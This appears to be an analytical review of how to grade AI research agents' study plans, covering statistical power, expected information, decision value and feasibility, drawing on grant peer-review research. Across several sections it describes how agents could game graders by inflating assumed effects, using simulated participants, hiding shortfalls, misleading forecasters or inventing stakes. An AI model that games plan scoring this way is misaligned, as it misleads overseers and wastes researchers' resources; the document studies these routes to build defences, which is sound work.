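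That benchmark did not reward agents for claiming more power than their studies had. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes underpowered protocols as widespread in studies by agents. The same caution applies here, because a small study that makes no claim about power has a different fault from one that claims 80% power.

The closest evidence about rewards comes from *ACTG-ARL* (2025), which trained a model to write artificial biomedical abstracts for a rubric reward. One very short sentence scored eight out of eight. The grader even gave it credit for sample size, on the grounds that it mentioned fruit flies and that animal studies rely on replicates. A grader this lenient would presumably also accept "we will recruit an adequately powered sample" as a power calculation.

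Agents can also get convenient pilot data by having a language model simulate the participants. In an example from *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), replacing 100 human answers with 1,000 simulated ones raises the calculated power from about 52% to over 99.9%. But a larger simulated sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model responds, which may differ from how people respond.

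The differences tend to make a plan look better powered than it is. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication studies in which simulated participants often showed larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original studies had found none. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that simulated answers also vary too little, which makes the calculated sample size far too small. Suppose a simulation makes the raw effect 50% too large and the standard deviation 40% too small. A true standardized effect of 0.25 then appears as 0.625, the formula gives 41 people per group instead of about 250, and a real study of that size has about 20% power.

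Simulated participants can give realistic answers and still produce the wrong effect size for a power calculation. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared simulated responses with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated responses resembled human ones was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the treatment effects. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants recovered the direction of human effects in three foreign-policy experiments, and suggests using them to identify treatments worth testing. Identifying treatments this way does not require an accurate effect size, but a power calculation does.

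We can still only infer whether agents would exploit all this for a higher plan score. A model that can apply the formula can presumably also solve it backwards for the assumed effect. The belief test of Højmark and colleagues would be easy to adapt, because nobody would have to run the studies. A developer could give two copies of an agent the same goals and earlier evidence, but lead only one to believe that the grader checks assumed effects. If the log of the ratio between their assumed effects has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 60 goals would give 80% power to detect a 20% inflation.

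### Seeds, test questions and repeated runs

In machine learning, the sample often consists of training runs or test questions. Two runs of the same method give different results because each starts from a different random seed, a number that determines the model's initial weights, among other things. Suppose a new method improves accuracy by one point and the standard deviation between seeds is also one point. The assumed effect is then one standard deviation, and 80% power takes about 17 runs of each method. With three seeds per method, the power is about 16%. The simple formula gives 23% because its threshold of 1.96 is too low when the standard deviation is estimated from so few runs.

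The size of the test set also limits power. Suppose two models differ by two points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions. A test with 500 questions has a power of about 29%, and reaching 80% takes nearly 2,000 questions. Extra questions don't reduce the variation between seeds, so a plan to show that one training method is better than another needs enough questions and enough seeds.

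Repeated runs are expensive, and some studies skip them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, used one long run for each agent and task in its main experiments and reported no error bars for them. The researchers repeated the runs four times on six of the benchmarks to see how much the results varied. The writer of a later plan could base the assumed variance on figures like those.

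Cost also makes it tempting to count the same evidence more than once. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three language models reviewed the same 465 proposed code changes. Pooling the reviews would have tripled the apparent sample, but a change that is hard for one model to review tends to be hard for the others, so the reviews are not independent. The pilot data implied that every model needed more than 465 changes. Instead of relying on pooling, the researchers reported the shortfall and based their main test on whether the results for all three models had the same direction. Under a rubric that only requires 80% power, their plan would score lower than a plan that hid the shortfall.

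A correct power calculation may also justify a small sample by assuming a large effect. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) tested only 16 configurations of a social simulation because of the number of model calls required. It justifies this number by assuming an effect of about 0.90, for which 16 configurations do give 80% power. If the effect were half as large, the power would be below 30%. A grader cannot tell from the calculation alone whether the assumed effect was chosen to fit the budget.

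### Checks before the study runs

The simplest check is to recalculate the power from the plan's stated inputs with ordinary statistical software. A language model acting as grader can do this easily if it passes the numbers to a program. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system, PowerGPT, in a randomised trial. Participants who used it got 94.1% of their completed sample-size calculations right, against 55.4% for those using textbooks, search engines and conventional software. But PowerGPT can suggest an effect size when a user cannot supply one, so a correct calculation may still rest on an assumption that nobody has justified.

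Simulation tests more of the plan. The grader asks for the analysis code, generates artificial data containing the assumed effect, and runs the code on thousands of these datasets. The share of significant results estimates the power. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) ran its preregistered analysis on 1,000 simulated experiments before the study itself. With 10,000 simulations, an estimate near 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points.

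The grader should build the expected dropout and clustering into the artificial data, and also run the code on data with no effect. In the example with classes of eight, code that ignores the classes finds a significant result 75% of the time when the effect is 0.5, which looks almost adequate. But it also finds one 13% of the time when there is no effect, rather than the correct 5%. Code that handles the classes correctly has the 58% power in the table. For repeated queries to language models, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites a recommendation from the US standards institute NIST to combine simulation with statistical models that represent dependence within clusters.

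The grader also has to choose how the artificial data depart from the agent's expectations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests that language models could help by generating some datasets that match a researcher's assumptions and others that challenge them.

None of this constrains the effect size the agent assumes, so the grader can fix the smallest effect worth detecting for each research goal and calculate the plan's power for that effect instead. This doesn't require knowing the true effect, because people can decide before the study which effects would be too small to matter. Lakens considers an explicit smallest effect of interest the strongest basis for a sample size.

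That decision strongly affects cost. In a two-group study, 80% power requires 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5, 175 for 0.3 and about 1,570 for 0.1. Even specialists may have little basis for choosing an effect size. The political persuasion study chose the effect that would reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness by a quarter, and admits to having "no scientific justification for this number". If the grader sets the effect too low, no affordable plan will pass, and agents will have an incentive to promise samples they cannot recruit. The next section covers whether the answer would be worth having even with a large enough sample.

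When nobody can defend a single assumed effect size, the grader can require the power at several. A study with 64 people per group has a power of 20% for an effect of 0.2, 40% for 0.3, 62% for 0.4 and 80% for 0.5. If the score depends on all four figures, the agent gains little by assuming a flatteringly large effect. Scoring this way also avoids a threshold at which a plan with 79% power gets nothing and a plan with 80% gets full credit.

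### Comparing the standard error with the claim

If a developer has some of the plans carried out (a later section discusses how to choose them), the standard errors in the finished studies provide a further check. A claim of 80% power implies a standard error no larger than the assumed effect divided by 2.8, or by 3.24 for 90% power.

Suppose an agent plans a study with 64 students per group, assuming that a teaching method raises exam scores by 5 points and that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent promises a standard error of at most 1.79 points. In the actual study, 51 students per group remain and the standard deviation is 12.5 points, so the standard error is 2.48 points. The assumed 5-point effect is only about 2 standard errors, so the study has about 52% power to detect it.

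The check works whether or not the teaching method helps, because the standard error depends on the sample, the variability of the scores and the design. A useless method tested on enough students gives a small standard error, and the plan passes. (For outcomes such as death rates, the standard error does change somewhat with the rates, but the grader can correct for that.)

Counting significant results does not separate a study's power from the truth of its hypothesis in this way. Suppose one agent's plans all have 80% power, but only 30% of its hypotheses are true. About 27.5% of its studies will be significant, including false positives. Another agent claims 80% power but has 29%, and tests only true hypotheses. About 29% of its studies will be significant, so it looks slightly better than the first agent, even though it overstated its power. Rewarding the count would also bring back the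 incentive to produce positive findings.

The standard error has to come from an analysis that accounts for clustering and follows the plan's exclusion rules. Otherwise an agent could make it smaller by treating classmates as independent or by dropping observations that increase it.

Even then, the check cannot detect an inflated assumed effect. If a plan assumes an effect of 0.5 when the true effect is 0.25, it implies a standard error of 0.18. The study achieves that with 64 people per group, so it passes. The grader can prevent this by setting the smallest effect the study must be able to detect, rather than relying on the plan's assumption. If the grader sets it at 0.25, the standard error has to be 0.09 or less, and the study fails because its standard error is twice that.

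An honest agent can also achieve less precision than it promised, because nobody can predict a standard deviation exactly. Suppose that for honest agents, the ratio of achieved to promised standard error averages 1 across studies, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A ratio of 1.2 in a single study is then unremarkable, but an average of 1.2 over 25 studies would be five standard errors above 1. That would be strong evidence that the agent systematically promises more precision than its studies achieve.

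## Checking that the question is worth asking

A plan can have a large enough sample and an honest power calculation and still address a question whose answer is already well known. A grader using a rubric may miss this, because a familiar question is easy to justify and leaves little to criticise. Anyone who scores plans therefore needs a way to estimate who would learn something from the study, and how much.

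### Whose beliefs the study would change

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, start from the premise that an experiment is valuable if it changes what scientists believe. Before anyone runs the experiment, its value is a sum over the possible outcomes:

value = sum of (probability of the outcome) × (value of the change in belief it would cause)

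The formula doesn't specify whose beliefs supply the probabilities or whose changes in belief count. A scientist driven by curiosity uses her own beliefs for both. If she wants to publish, she still uses her own probabilities but counts the change in her peers' beliefs. Reviewers of her proposal use their own probabilities and may count either their own learning or their colleagues'.

Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In their example, 70% of the field is convinced there is none and 30% is just as convinced there is. Scientists value the result at 1 if it proves them wrong and at 0 if it proves them right.

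| Who is judging the experiment | Value |
|---|---|
| An investigator who cares only about her own learning | 0 |
| An investigator who is sure there is no life and wants to publish | 0.3 |
| An investigator who is sure there is life and wants to publish | 0.7 |
| Proposal reviewers who count only their own learning | 0 |
| Proposal reviewers who count the whole field's learning | 0.42 |

The last figure is an average across all reviewers. The 70% who expect no life think that 30% of their colleagues will change their minds, and the other 30% think that 70% will, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

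An investigator who is rewarded after the results are in does best to study a question when she is certain of the answer and her peers are largely convinced of the opposite. If they were completely convinced, they would dismiss her result as a fluke. Reviewers who judge her plan don't share her certainty, so they expect the study to fail and to teach them little. She does better with them by proposing a study that they think is equally likely to go either way. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that proposals will always be more cautious than the work in prestigious journals. For the same reason, they expect Registered Reports to redirect what journals publish, but they don't say this would be bad overall.

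The reviewers in this model turn down long shots, but they don't favor foregone conclusions, so the model doesn't explain trivial hypotheses. One possible explanation is that real reviewers mark a proposal down for anything that might go wrong.

### How human reviewers treat risk

In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, Gallo and Schmaling asked 605 scientists to score an imaginary proposal based on invented comments from another reviewer. Each participant scored a control version and one version with an added risk. The odds of a worse overall score were 15 times higher if the investigator had little experience of leading research, 22 times higher if there were no pilot studies, and 36 times higher if both were true. Significance and innovation were more closely tied to the overall score in the control version, so a proposal's importance seems to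 have counted for less when there was an added risk. The published version, *Peer review* (2022), adds that risks predicted scores more strongly than strengths did.

The confidence intervals are very wide (3.4 to 66 for the inexperienced investigator), and nobody read a real proposal. None of the added risks concerned the question. But demanding pilot studies still affects which questions researchers choose, since pilot data are easiest to get for an idea that already seems to work.

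*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) provides evidence from real decisions. It covers 103,164 cycles of the R01, the standard grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives to biomedical laboratories. At the end of a cycle, investigators can compete for a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

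| Sign of risk in the first cycle | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | −9.5 points |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | −11.1 points |
| A move away from the investigator's own earlier work | −6.9 points |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | −4.0 points |

Azoulay and Greenblatt consider these figures a lower bound because their data leave out proposals that never won a first grant. However, the figures don't isolate how reviewers judge plans. The researchers inferred risk from the results of the first grant cycle, which reviewers could also see when deciding on a renewal, so some of the penalty may be for failing rather than for proposing something risky.

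Some of the penalty may also be justified, since scientists can be overconfident about their own projects and a public funder has to show steady success. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge this but suspect that the penalty is too large. It was steeper in novel areas of research, and among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. They also found that novelty was associated with higher renewal rates, so a grader that rewards novelty isn't necessarily rewarding risk.

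Part of the caution may come from the way agencies combine scores. NIH ranks proposals mainly by their average score, which favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed experienced biomedical researchers real project abstracts with randomly assigned review scores and asked which projects they would fund. The researchers preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, if the variance of the scores was higher by 1. At that rate, they would choose a project with five scores of 8, four of 4 and one of 3, which averages 5.9, over a project that all ten reviewers scored 6.

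Participants liked disagreement about a project more when the project was close to their own field. In a second experiment, they dropped the disputed projects first when the budget was cut, but did not add many when they got extra money. Carson and colleagues estimate that using the preferences of experts closer to a project's field would reverse about 10% of funding decisions when money is tight.

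A developer who averages several graders' scores also loses information about how much the graders disagreed. But rewarding disagreement would be risky, because an agent could produce it by writing ambiguously. Disagreement between repeated gradings by one model may also be just noise.

The evidence on Registered Reports is more reassuring. For the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers compare 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The Registered Reports had higher average ratings on every criterion. The difference was slight for the novelty of the question, and the uncertainty ranged from a modest advantage for Registered Reports to a slight disadvantage. Reviewing plans had not made the questions noticeably less novel. But studies weren't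 randomly assigned to the format, and the ratings don't directly test Gross and Bergstrom's prediction because a novel question isn't necessarily a risky one.

The share of supported hypotheses comes closer to a test of whether reviewers favour open questions. As the first section described, 44% of Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis. If every hypothesis had an even chance of being true and every study had 80–90% power, the figure would be between 42.5% and 47.5%. The observed share is consistent with reviewers favouring open questions, but many other mixtures of hypotheses would give the same number.

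### What language models favour

Language models may be more conservative reviewers than people are. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested model reviewers on six proposals to a British funder. The models' comments were mostly valid but tended to check compliance rather than judge the proposal as a whole. Both samples are small and GPT-4o is an old model, so a developer should test the current grader instead of assuming it has the same fault.

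Models may also make proposals more conventional. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, estimated how much of each US grant abstract a language model had written, then measured how closely the abstract resembled work the same agency had funded the year before. The final version covers 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Abstracts with more model-written text were less distinctive, even compared with the same investigator's other abstracts. Among awards, moving from low to high use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of four or five percentile points.

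The same move was also associated with a funding chance about four percentage points higher at NIH, but it made no detectable difference at the National Science Foundation. An agent that learned from NIH's decisions might therefore learn to write proposals that resemble last year's winners. The evidence is only correlational, and the measure compares the text of abstracts, so some of the change may be in how applicants describe their ideas.

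### Safe choices when results earn the reward

Rewarding results does not reliably encourage bolder questions. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, point out that colleagues who see only the outcome can't tell whether a scientist with nothing to show attempted something difficult or did very little work. Rewarding success alone gives scientists a reason to work hard, which they would lack if colleagues also rewarded failure, but it makes risky projects less attractive.

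In the paper's numerical example, a project with risk r fails with probability r even if the scientist works as hard as possible, and a success is worth r on average. At full effort, the expected value is therefore r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r is one half. Under the reward scheme that scientists would choose for themselves, they take less risk and work less hard, and the expected value falls to 0.203.

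The distortion disappears in this model if the community can observe effort. Research agents' logs record what they tried and how much computing they used, so a developer could reward an honest failed attempt without also rewarding idleness. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that Registered Reports may make risky research more attractive, since a null result no longer prevents publication. This is compatible with their earlier argument, because plan review makes risky projects harder to get approved but protects researchers from null results once they have approval.

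Agents can converge on safe ideas even when nobody is scoring their plans. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments and uses the measured performance as the reward. Ideas that failed to run scored zero. They used this reward to train a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which compares proposals within a group. In one of two tasks, the model proposed ways to make a small language model learn better in 25 minutes of training.

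At the start of training, 51 of the 128 proposals in a batch used one of two simple ideas: swapping one standard way of rescaling the network's internal values for another, or averaging the network's weights over recent checkpoints. After 68 rounds, 119 did. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each batch fluctuated without clearly improving. The model's reasoning before each proposal also got steadily shorter. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning were less likely to run, and suspect these ideas were more complicated.

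This is a sensible response to a reward that treats each proposal separately. Suppose a simple idea always runs and scores 0.5, while an ambitious one scores 0.7 when it runs but fails to run 70% of the time. The ambitious idea averages 0.21, so training discourages it. Yet at least one of 128 different ambitious ideas would almost certainly run and score 0.7, which is higher than any simple idea would score. A developer looking for discoveries cares about the best result, but the reward is based on the average.

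*REI* (2026) reports the same narrowing in research on recommender systems, where changing the training objective can quickly improve the score, while a deeper redesign may take several iterations to do so. Both rewards depended on results, so safe choices aren't limited to plan scoring, and a developer can't prevent them just by running the studies.

Selection can favour caution even among researchers who ignore incentives. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories whose methods spread when they earn credit. Risk-taking is more likely to spread when the reward for a risky success is larger. Developers who keep the agents with the most reliable scores are selecting in a similar way.

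We don't yet know how much a plan score narrows the questions an agent asks. Goel and colleagues supplied the goal in their experiment, so the agent could play it safe only in its choice of method. An agent that also picks the goal has much more room to play it safe.

### Calculating the expected information

Gross and Bergstrom's formula can be turned into a number that a grader can compute. If the value of a change in belief comes from a logarithmic scoring rule, the value of an experiment equals its mutual information, the average amount by which the result reduces uncertainty. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. For a hypothesis with probability p, the uncertainty is:

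H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

To calculate a study's expected information, the grader needs its power, its false-positive rate and a prior, which is the probability that the hypothesis is true before the study. With a prior of 0.5, 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A significant result, which has a 42.5% chance, raises the probability of the hypothesis to 94% and leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. A non-significant result lowers the probability to 17% and leaves 0.67 bits. On average 0.52 bits remain, so the expected information is 0.48 bits.

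With a prior of 0.95, even a non-significant result leaves the hypothesis 80% likely, and the expected information is much lower, at 0.09 bits.

| Prior | Bits at 80% power | Bits at 29% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column uses the power of the study from the last section whose true effect was half the assumed size. At that power, a study of a completely open question provides slightly less information than a well-powered study of a question whose answer is already almost certain. The grader should therefore use its own estimate of power. Otherwise, an agent that inflates its assumed effect will gain here too.

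The prior must not come from the agent, which could raise its score from 0.09 to 0.48 by describing a near-certainty as an even bet. It should come from independent forecasters, either people or models, with no stake in the plan's score. If someone later carries out the plan, the developer can reward the forecasters using a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating an honest probability.

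When forecasters disagree, the result depends on whether their forecasts are averaged before or after the information is calculated. Suppose half of them give a hypothesis a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. Averaging the forecasts first gives a prior of 0.5, and the information is then 0.48 bits. Calculating the information for each forecaster and then averaging gives about 0.11 bits. The second method repeats the mistake of the Mars reviewers who counted only their own learning, and it would discourage agents from proposing studies that settle disputes.

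Both methods give low scores to hypotheses that the forecasters consider unlikely. If all the forecasters put a hypothesis at 0.05, the plan gets 0.12 bits, however good the agent's reasons for believing it. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the hypothesis is true. By its own probabilities, the study would shift the forecasters' beliefs by 0.79 bits on average, more than any study in the table. The grader can't simply accept the agent's confidence, but it can record the agent's forecasts and give them some weight once the agent has repeatedly been right where the forecasters were wrong. This would not bring back the reward for positive findings, because an agent can also be right by predicting that an effect is absent.

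An agent could game the forecasters by keeping them ignorant, because they will give a probability near 0.5 to a hypothesis they don't understand. It could choose an obscure topic, word the hypothesis vaguely, or leave out earlier studies that nearly answered the question. Forecasters therefore need a precise statement of what would count as a positive result, and they need to search the literature themselves.

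Better forecasting doesn't stop an agent from earning reward with coin-flip questions that nobody needs answered. An agent could propose testing whether a network trained from random seed 41 will score higher than one trained from seed 42. No forecaster can do better than a probability of 0.5, and two short runs answer the question, so the study yields a full bit of information, about twice as much as the well-powered study of an open question in the table.

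### Looking for variety across a batch

A grader that reads one plan at a time can't detect that an agent proposes the same study for every goal. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures diversity across a set of research proposals, and a developer can do the same with batches of proposals from before and during training.

One simple measure is the effective number of ideas, which is 1 divided by the chance that two random draws from the batch are the same idea. Si and colleagues don't report this number, but their counts give a rough estimate. If the two simple ideas were equally common and every other proposal was different, it fell from about 12 to 2.3. The average reward was rising at the time, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

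Rewarding variety is harder than measuring it. In another trial, on their other task, Si and colleagues penalised proposals for sharing words with those from the previous round. The penalty kept the proposals from growing more alike, but the reward was not markedly higher than in the original run.

A penalty on shared words is also easy to game. The agent can paraphrase, or propose separate tests of one method in French, German and Dutch. Grouping plans by method catches the paraphrases but can miss trivial variations that look like different methods. A stricter test is to ask forecasters how the result of one plan would change their forecast for another. If success in French would raise their forecast for German from 0.5 to 0.95, the German study would add only 0.09 bits of information after that success. The test still can't stop an agent from filling its batch with unrelated questions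 about random seeds.

### Asking what would change

The grader can exclude questions that nobody needs answered by asking whether either result would change a decision. Gross and Bergstrom extend their model this way in an appendix to their 2021 paper, defining the value of a result as the improvement a decision-maker expects from acting on it.

The studies in the following invented examples all have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. In each example, someone must decide whether to adopt a treatment, which brings a gain if it works and a loss if it doesn't. The last column shows how much the study improves the decision on average.

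| Question | Prior | Bits | Gain if it works | Loss if it doesn't | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.50 | 0.48 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Near-certainty | 0.95 | 0.09 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Important long shot | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1,000 | 100 | 35 |
| Question nobody needs answered | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The near-certainty is not worth testing because the treatment would still be 80% likely to work after a disappointing result, so the decision-maker would adopt it either way. Testing the long shot provides a quarter as much information as testing the open question but is worth nearly as much, since a success would matter ten times more. In a similar example from Gross and Bergstrom, an antiviral drug for COVID-19 could be well worth testing even if most scientists doubted it would work.

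An agent can game this check by inventing a decision or exaggerating the stakes. It can easily claim that hospitals will revise their guidelines if the result is positive, and multiplying both the gain and the loss by ten multiplies the value by ten. The developer should therefore get the stakes from people who face the decision, and ask them what they would do after each result before showing them the agent's answer. If they would do the same thing either way, the agent's claim that the question is important is false.

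Much basic research informs no decision that anyone can yet name, so a strict version of the check would push agents towards applied work with quick answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues similarly worry that in forecasting markets, easily testable claims could crowd out difficult but important questions. They propose reserving part of the budget for uncertain projects and choosing among the technically credible ones by lottery. If a developer used such a lottery for agents' plans, every plan above the credibility threshold would have the same chance, so an agent would gain nothing by making an acceptable plan look safer. It could still win more often by submitting many acceptable plans, unless the developer limits entries.

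## Checking that the design can be carried out

A plan can address an open question with an adequate sample and still require more time, money or participants than anyone will have. This is easy to miss when reading the plan, because half a sentence can describe months of work. The author therefore gets credit for an ambitious plan immediately, but has to deal with its demands only if someone tries to carry it out.

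### How applicants promise too much

Human researchers face this temptation when they apply for grants, and the language of their applications has become more promotional. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined the abstracts of 901,717 projects that NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. It identified 139 adjectives often used to promote the work, such as "novel" and "transformative". The share of abstracts with at least one of them rose from 72% to 97%.

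Their archive held no rejected applications, so it could not show whether promotional words help. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared funded and unfunded proposals. Among 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, the estimated chance of success rose from 11% for those with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most, after adjusting for the applicants' track records and other differences. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found a similar association in more than 11,000 biomedical applications, which seem to come largely from the same data. The unadjusted difference is tiny, though. Promotional words made up 0.93% of funded NIH applications and 0.89% of rejected ones, which is three or four words in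 an application of average length.

It is also unclear whether the words cause the success. Peng and colleagues found more of them in proposals that drew on unusual combinations of earlier work, so applicants with original ideas may describe those ideas more enthusiastically. Applicants may also be copying the funder's language. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in National Institutes of Health Funding Opportunity Announcements* found 138 of the 139 adjectives in NIH's calls for proposals.

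A developer can test whether a grader responds to such words by replacing them with neutral ones and grading the plan again. For example, Qiu and colleagues replace "revolutionary innovation" with "different innovation". The proposed study stays the same, so any consistent change in the score is grader bias.

A proposal can use promotional words without making promises that nobody can keep. *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) examined such promises more directly, in a survey of 704 applicants, reviewers and panel members run through the main research funder in Flanders. About 75% of applicants admitted to overstating their confidence in a proposal's predictions at least sometimes, and 28% said they did so regularly. Respondents who reported more questionable practices did not report more success in winning grants. But that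 comparison combined many practices, including careless reviewing, so it doesn't show whether overstating confidence helps applicants win grants.

*Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* (Conix, De Block and Vaesen, 2021) argues that funders leave applicants little choice but to make claims without adequate grounds. Most application forms require a detailed timeline with milestones and expected results, and even a scrupulous applicant cannot predict research that precisely. A rubric that rewards a detailed timeline puts an agent in the same position, and the agent will supply dates whether or not it has any basis for them.

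### Applications written with AI

AI has made this kind of material very easy to produce. NIH (2025) reported in a policy notice that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now accepts at most six per investigator per calendar year, and it does not consider an application the applicant's own idea if AI substantially developed any section of it. The University of California, San Francisco requires its investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section of their applications, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

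Other funders are also receiving more applications, though AI may not be the main reason. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications in its latest round of Starting Grants, 60% more than the year before, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). But the council had widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it.

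The parts of an application that describe arrangements rather than science may be the easiest to generate. In *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship*, Kamerlin asked Google's Gemini 3 to explain how an imaginary postdoctoral fellow and Kamerlin's own laboratory would exchange knowledge, and it produced a fluent draft. The draft could not be evidence that such an exchange would work, since the fellow did not exist, but a reviewer reading it in a real application would have had no way to tell.

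There is some evidence that AI-assisted applicants carry out their projects. Qian and colleagues found that NIH grants with more model-written text in their abstracts had about 5% more publications in the first year or two, though not more highly cited ones. They found no relationship for National Science Foundation grants. These are only associations, and researchers can publish a paper even if they dropped half of what they had promised.

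Funders are looking for ways to check. UKRI, the main public research funder in the United Kingdom, announced in September 2026 that it would use interviews and other in-person verification for higher-risk awards. It is more cautious about AI reviewers, and will first compare their conclusions about past applications with people's decisions. Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) that, in an earlier call funded by UKRI, AI eliminated half the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any person read them. After a backlash, the organisers agreed to reassess all the applications, it reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

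An overall score is a weak check, whether a model or a person gives it. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six fairly small open-weight models score 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores correlated with individual reviewers' scores at 0.19 on average, and the reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.24.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

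The most direct evidence about AI plans comes from an experiment in which researchers spent months carrying them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system the other 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, and the instructions had asked for projects that would fit into three months.

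The participants worked on their idea for 103 hours on average, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and they submitted their code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source, wrote 181 reviews. In an earlier study, experts had scored the same ideas as written proposals, so Si and colleagues could compare each idea's scores, out of ten, before and after execution.

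| Measure | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Whether the AI ideas were actually worse is less certain. Their final average was lower on every measure, but none of these differences is significant when each idea counts as one observation. Some become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts as an independent observation, but four or five reviewers read each project, and reviews of the same project aren't independent. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores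 would differ, and they acknowledge that they lacked the statistical power to confirm it directly.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the larger fall. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects as about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. However, participants with AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them, which may have made a small difference.

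The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Si and colleagues prompted it for ideas and did not train it on plan scores, so it had not learned through reward to impress these reviewers. Much stronger models are now available, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to what a current agent would do. Training on plan scores could make the gap larger or smaller.

### Why the scores fell

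The AI system did propose more than the participants could carry out. It often called for experts or native speakers to evaluate a large set of outputs. One of its ideas was a way of prompting a model to adapt to different cultures, and a reviewer of the idea thought the analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the participant used a language model as the judge instead. A reviewer of the finished project objected that without human evaluation, it was hard to know whether the outputs had improved.

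Participants replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six of the 24 projects based on AI ideas and in none of the 19 based on human ideas. If the source of the idea made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Yet these six projects explain little of the gap. When Si and colleagues left them out, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly further. The more important reason was that reviewers judged different things before and after execution. Reviewers of the ideas tended to assume that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. They seldom discussed the details of the experiment, and they almost entirely overlooked missing baselines (existing methods that a new one should be compared with) and how much computing the method would take. Reviewers of the finished projects noticed both. One found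 that an elaborate method hardly improved on a simple prompt asking for empathy, and another that a method took too much computing.

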